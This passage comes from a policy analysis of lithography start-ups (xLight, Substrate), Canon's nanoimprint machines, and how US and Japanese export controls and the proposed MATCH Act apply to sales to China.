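Two American start-ups also want to make advanced lithography cheaper, both with particle accelerators. One of them, xLight, would replace only the light source in ASML's machines, which now make EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. xLight wants to generate the light outside the fab with a free-electron laser, which uses a beam of fast electrons, and pipe it to as many as 20 machines. Patel and colleagues expect a modest improvement at best, because other factors, such as how fast the wafer stage moves and how hot the mirrors get, soon limit the gain from a brighter source. In October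 2025 xLight was still building its first prototype and had not exposed a wafer.

xLight has since attracted $150 million in US government funding, according to 3DTested (2026), and by June it was in talks to raise $350 million more, according to Dina (2026) in *xLight EUV bet*. Dina's headline describes xLight as breaking ASML's monopoly, which is hard to reconcile with a product that plugs into ASML's machines. xLight needs ASML's cooperation, and Liang (2026) reported in August, in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*, that it was seeking an agreement. Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* that by September ASML saw no reason to try free-electron lasers, given the progress of its own technology, and was backing a 1,000-watt version of the tin source. That is twice the power Patel gives for the current source.

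Substrate wants to replace the whole lithography machine with one that uses X-rays, and to run it in its own fabs. It launched publicly in October 2025 with $100 million in funding. It aims to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to below $10,000 by the end of the decade (Van Gerven, 2025, *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*).

Substrate has demonstrated more than xLight. It has exposed wafers at US national laboratories, and its published images include lines 12 nm wide, repeating every 36 nm. The coming generations of chips need a spacing of 20 to 22 nm, although Patel and colleagues note that Substrate may not have been trying for the tightest spacing possible. Substrate claims an overlay of 1.6 nm, better than Canon's 2.2 to 2.4 nm but worse than ASML's 0.9 nm. It also claims that its lithography will halve the cost of a wafer. Patel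 and colleagues modelled the saving on favourable assumptions and got 25 percent, close to the maximum for nanoimprint. SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, but gave the analysis to staff who had not seen Substrate's confidential information.

TechInsights, another chip research firm, is more sceptical. In *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, Hutcheson (2025) quotes industry experts who think Substrate has "something", but he notes that IBM demonstrated a similar technique in the early 1990s. He writes that Substrate has developed part of one step among the thousands in chipmaking. Because Substrate does not plan to sell its machine, it can add to the supply of AI chips only by mastering all the other steps.

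Hutcheson also doubts the timetable. By his count, EUV took 29 years to displace DUV in leading fabs. Chipmakers have largely settled their next processes, so he expects the next opening for a new kind of lithography in 2030, and machines would already have to be reaching fabs to be ready by then. Patel and colleagues estimate a similar date for Substrate in the best case, allowing two years to mature the process, one for customers to design chips and one to raise output.

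Canon is further along than either start-up, and customers are already testing its machines. But Patel says EUV took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production. At that pace, counting from Canon's shipment to Texas in 2024, nanoimprint would reach volume production between 2029 and 2031. Canon's target is 2027, two to four years earlier, though memory is an easier place to start.

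## Whether nanoimprint could weaken export controls

A Chinese fab could get nanoimprint by buying Canon's machine or by using one that Chinese engineers built. Export controls can block the purchase but have much less power over a Chinese machine, and some critics think the controls encourage China to build one.

### What US law covers

The US control list already included imprint machines when the government added two more entries for them in December 2024. The current wording is in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

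| Entry | What it covers | Canon's machine |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.f.2 | Imprint machines that can print features of 45 nm or less | Covered, at 14 nm |
| 3B001.f.5 (new) | Imprint machines with overlay better than 1.5 nm | Not covered, at 2.2 to 2.4 nm |
| 3B993.f.2 (new) | Imprint machines with overlay above 1.5 nm and up to 4.0 nm | Covered |
| 3B001.i | Imprint templates for certain chips | Depends on the chip |

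Canon promises an overlay of 4 nm or better. The limit in the looser of the new entries is exactly 4 nm, so the Bureau probably wrote that entry with this machine in mind. The equivalent limit for immersion machines is 2.4 nm.

The Bureau uses the 3B993 category for equipment that can help make advanced chips but also has legitimate uses in making older ones. Such equipment needs a licence only when it goes to certain blacklisted companies. The older 45 nm entry requires a licence to ship a nanoimprint machine, such as the one at the Texas Institute for Electronics, from the United States to any buyer in China.

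US law can also apply to machines that Canon ships from Japan. Under its foreign direct product rules, the US government claims control over certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that any chip came from a factory with at least one American tool, so a foreign machine containing a single chip is probably covered. Canon's machine has a clearer link to American technology, since Molecular Imprints worked on nanoimprint in Texas.

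Two of these rules concern chipmaking equipment. One applies to anything bound for China, but it covers imprint machines only if their overlay is better than 1.5 nm, which excludes Canon's. The other covers Canon's machine, but only when a party to the deal has a "Footnote 5" mark on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. The mark identifies companies that help, or could help, China produce advanced chips.

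Neither rule requires Canon to get a US licence for a sale from Japan. Both exempt 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, on the reasoning that their governments can control the equipment themselves. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, an online copy of the regulations, still showed the list of countries in early March 2026. Even if Canon improved its overlay to 1 nm, the Japanese government would still decide whether to allow the sale.

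### What Japanese law covers

Japan sets its technical thresholds in the Ministry of International Trade and Industry's *Ministerial Order Specifying Goods and Technologies* (1991), which the successor ministry has amended many times. The order gives the permitted positioning error of machine tools in thousandths of a millimetre, so Koch and Patel are wrong, at least in general, that Japan "doesn't publish exact numbers". They also write that Japan probably restricts Canon's machine.

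Japan very likely restricts exports of nanoimprint machines to China. According to press reports, the chipmaking equipment that Japan added to its control list in July 2023 does not include imprint machines by name. But Japan also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries agree on a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and each controls them through its own laws. The American 45 nm entry appears to come from that list. If so, Japan should have an equivalent, and Canon would need a licence from Tokyo to sell to China. In 2021, Khan advised governments, including Japan's, to "keep" controlling nanoimprint, which is consistent with Japan already having such a control.

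Even with a licence requirement, Japan could approve a sale to a Chinese sensor or memory maker that the United States would have refused, because members of the arrangement make their own licensing decisions.

### The re-export argument

Koch and Patel see a "serious gap" in the Japanese rules, which do not prohibit re-export. A company outside China could buy Canon's machine and ship it to "any Chinese leading fab". They doubt that the machine would perform like EUV there, but think SMIC or a Huawei affiliate might try it because they have no better option. They conclude that Washington should end its exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands.

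The American rule closes part of this gap. A shipment to a Footnote 5 company may need a US licence, depending on where the machine is shipped from and who ships it.

| Who ships Canon's machine to a Footnote 5 company | US licence |
|---|---|
| Canon, from Japan | Not required |
| A German company, from Germany | Not required |
| A Korean company, from South Korea | Required unless Korea has equivalent controls |
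| Any company, from Singapore | Required |
| A Chinese-owned company, from any country | Required |
| Another Chinese company, within China | Required |

These answers treat Canon's machine as a 3B993 item, although it also fits the older 45 nm entry. Any imprint machine with overlay this tight would presumably fit both entries, so if the older one took precedence, 3B993 would cover nothing.

Koch and Patel's phrase "any Chinese leading fab" is therefore too broad. A broker in Singapore who sold the machine to a marked company without a licence would be breaking US law. But the rule leaves a gap when the buyer is an unmarked Chinese company, because the seller needs a US licence only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a marked company is involved. The buyer would break the law by passing the machine on to a marked company, but to enforce this, American officials would have to find out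 about a transfer between two companies inside China.

A diverted machine would also be hard to keep running. At the template life that customers report, a four-cell system uses 48 templates a day. A fab that obtained the machine through a broker would need a steady supply of templates, and regular shipments are presumably harder to hide than a single machine. The fab could make its own templates, but it would then need an electron-beam writer, which is also on the US list, and a machine for copying the master.

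Templates might therefore be a better point of control than the machine itself, but the US entry for them looks incomplete. It covers templates for chips in category 3A001, while AI processors are in a separate category, 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a second entry for EUV masks that the general mask entry leaves out, but no such second entry for imprint templates. A template for an AI processor might still count as an accessory of a controlled machine, though an explicit entry would remove the doubt.

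### A second seller in an allied country

If Canon's machine could replace EUV machines, ASML would lose its monopoly, but China would not necessarily gain access. The machine would still come from Japan, whose government already controls exports of immersion machines to all regions. DNP, which develops the templates, is also Japanese. The US government would also keep some direct influence, because Canon's imprint subsidiary is in Texas and US rules restrict Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China.

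But the arrangement would be less secure than the present one. Today the Dutch government can keep EUV machines out of China by itself. With two suppliers, the Dutch and Japanese governments would both have to refuse, and each might worry that the other country's company would make the sale instead. They already face this problem with immersion machines, which ASML and Nikon both sell. A successful Canon machine would extend the problem to the most advanced chips.

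### China's own routes

The Hangzhou company Prinano has built its own imprint machine. It shipped the first of its PL-SR series to a maker of specialised chips on 1 August 2025, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. Like Canon's, the machine prints one field at a time. Notebookcheck reports that it can form features more than seven times as tall as they are wide and join imprints into patterns up to 300 mm across. Neither figure measures overlay or defects, the problems that hold Canon back.

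Prinano is aiming first at flash memory, tiny displays, chip packaging and silicon photonics. These use repetitive patterns, whereas processors need many different ones. Koch and Patel call Prinano "much less mature" than Canon, "for now". They also mention Nanonex, an American maker with fewer than 100 machines worldwide, mostly in university laboratories. Basic imprint equipment is evidently not hard to build, but it is difficult to make it accurate and clean enough for a fab.

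Prinano's latest claim, from June 2026, concerns photonic chips, which carry signals as light. These are much easier to make with nanoimprint than AI processors, because the channels that guide the light are typically hundreds of nanometres wide and a simple photonic chip has few fine layers to align. The pattern still has to be smooth, since rough edges scatter light. AI data centres use photonic chips to move data between the processors that do the computing, but success with photonic chips is little evidence that nanoimprint can make those processors.

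China makes its AI processors by multi-patterning on immersion machines. According to an April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, this costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's production, with yields as low as 20 percent. The cost figure presumably refers to whole wafers, because a yield of 20 percent instead of 60 would alone triple the cost of a working chip. The report nevertheless gave a Chinese production target of 1.6 million dies, or individual chips, for 2026.

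A Chinese fab could roughly triple its output of working chips without buying another lithography machine if it could raise its yield from 20 to 60 percent. A 300 mm wafer holds about 65 chips of 8 square centimetres, so 1.6 million working chips take about 123,000 wafers at a yield of 20 percent and about 41,000 at 60 percent.

Nanoimprint might well lower the yield instead. At 0.03 defects per square centimetre, the highest reading in Resnick's slides, about nine in ten chips this size would have at least one defect after ten imprinted layers. At that rate, a fab that already makes AI processors by multi-patterning, even wastefully, has little reason to switch its critical layers to nanoimprint.

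China is also trying to build an EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's goal was working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Dylan Patel says EUV took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production. If China took as long after making working chips between 2028 and 2030, it would reach volume output between 2033 and 2037. Its engineers may need less time than ASML did because they know the design works, but they would also need mirrors and light sources that match those from Zeiss and Trumpf.

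### Whether the controls can last

Supporters of controls argue that controls are meant to cause such delays. The AEI report argues that controls provide years of delay, and proposes defining the controls by what a tool can do instead of by the technology it uses. An April 2025 preprint argues that export controls speed up construction of a rival supply chain, because Chinese chipmakers that cannot buy foreign equipment have to pay for a domestic replacement.

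The Bureau of Industry and Security gives evidence for both positions. It describes how China has responded to the restrictions by funding its own equipment makers and building more fabs, but it also notes that Chinese leaders have wanted a chip industry free of foreign suppliers for decades, so some of this spending would have happened anyway. CSET's market figures show Chinese firms gaining ground in other equipment but hardly any in lithography, where the controls are tightest. This suggests that controls delay a rival more where the equipment is hard to copy.

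Neither argument is specifically about nanoimprint, so what follows is inference. AEI's proposal would favour entries like the American ones for imprint machines, which set limits on feature size and overlay. Many other entries name EUV, including those for its masks, the films that protect the masks, and the equipment that coats wafers with EUV resist. A fab using nanoimprint needs none of these, so restricting them would not slow it. The imprint entries would cover a better machine from Canon or from a new company in a country that applies the same limits.

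Feature size and overlay only partly show what a nanoimprint machine can do. Canon's machine easily meets the 45 nm threshold, but defects and short template life still prevent it from making AI processors economically. Limits on defects and template life would address the real obstacle more directly but would be harder to enforce, because both depend on the customer's wafers and pattern as well as the machine. A cautious government would probably accept controlling some machines too early.

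The preprint's argument supports letting Canon sell to Chinese fabs. If Canon cannot, Prinano has the home market to itself, and its early customers will help it find and fix its machines' defects. This risk is greater for nanoimprint than for EUV, because an imprint machine costs about a tenth as much and needs neither EUV's mirrors nor its light source. Sales by Canon could take customers from Prinano and keep Chinese fabs dependent on Japanese templates, but they would also give Chinese engineers a better machine to study. The case for selling is therefore strongest for sensors and other simple chips, where Prinano is already competing and the machine would add little to China's supply of AI processors.

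### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would put pressure on the exemptions that Koch and Patel criticise. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the bill would restrict the sale and servicing of equipment from ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. Negotiators have replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get US permission first. ASML has a lot at stake because it expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China.

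The bill is not yet law. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, both summarised in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Faisal describes his endorsement as the last approval the measures needed to go into the package, which Congress could release within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president would have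 to sign it.

Faisal's account does not mention Canon, so the effect on nanoimprint depends on which equipment the final text lists. If the list includes imprint machines and Japan does not match the American rules within 150 days, the United States would presumably require a US licence for sales from Japan. The servicing rule could matter as much for any machine a Chinese fab had already obtained, especially if it covered templates.
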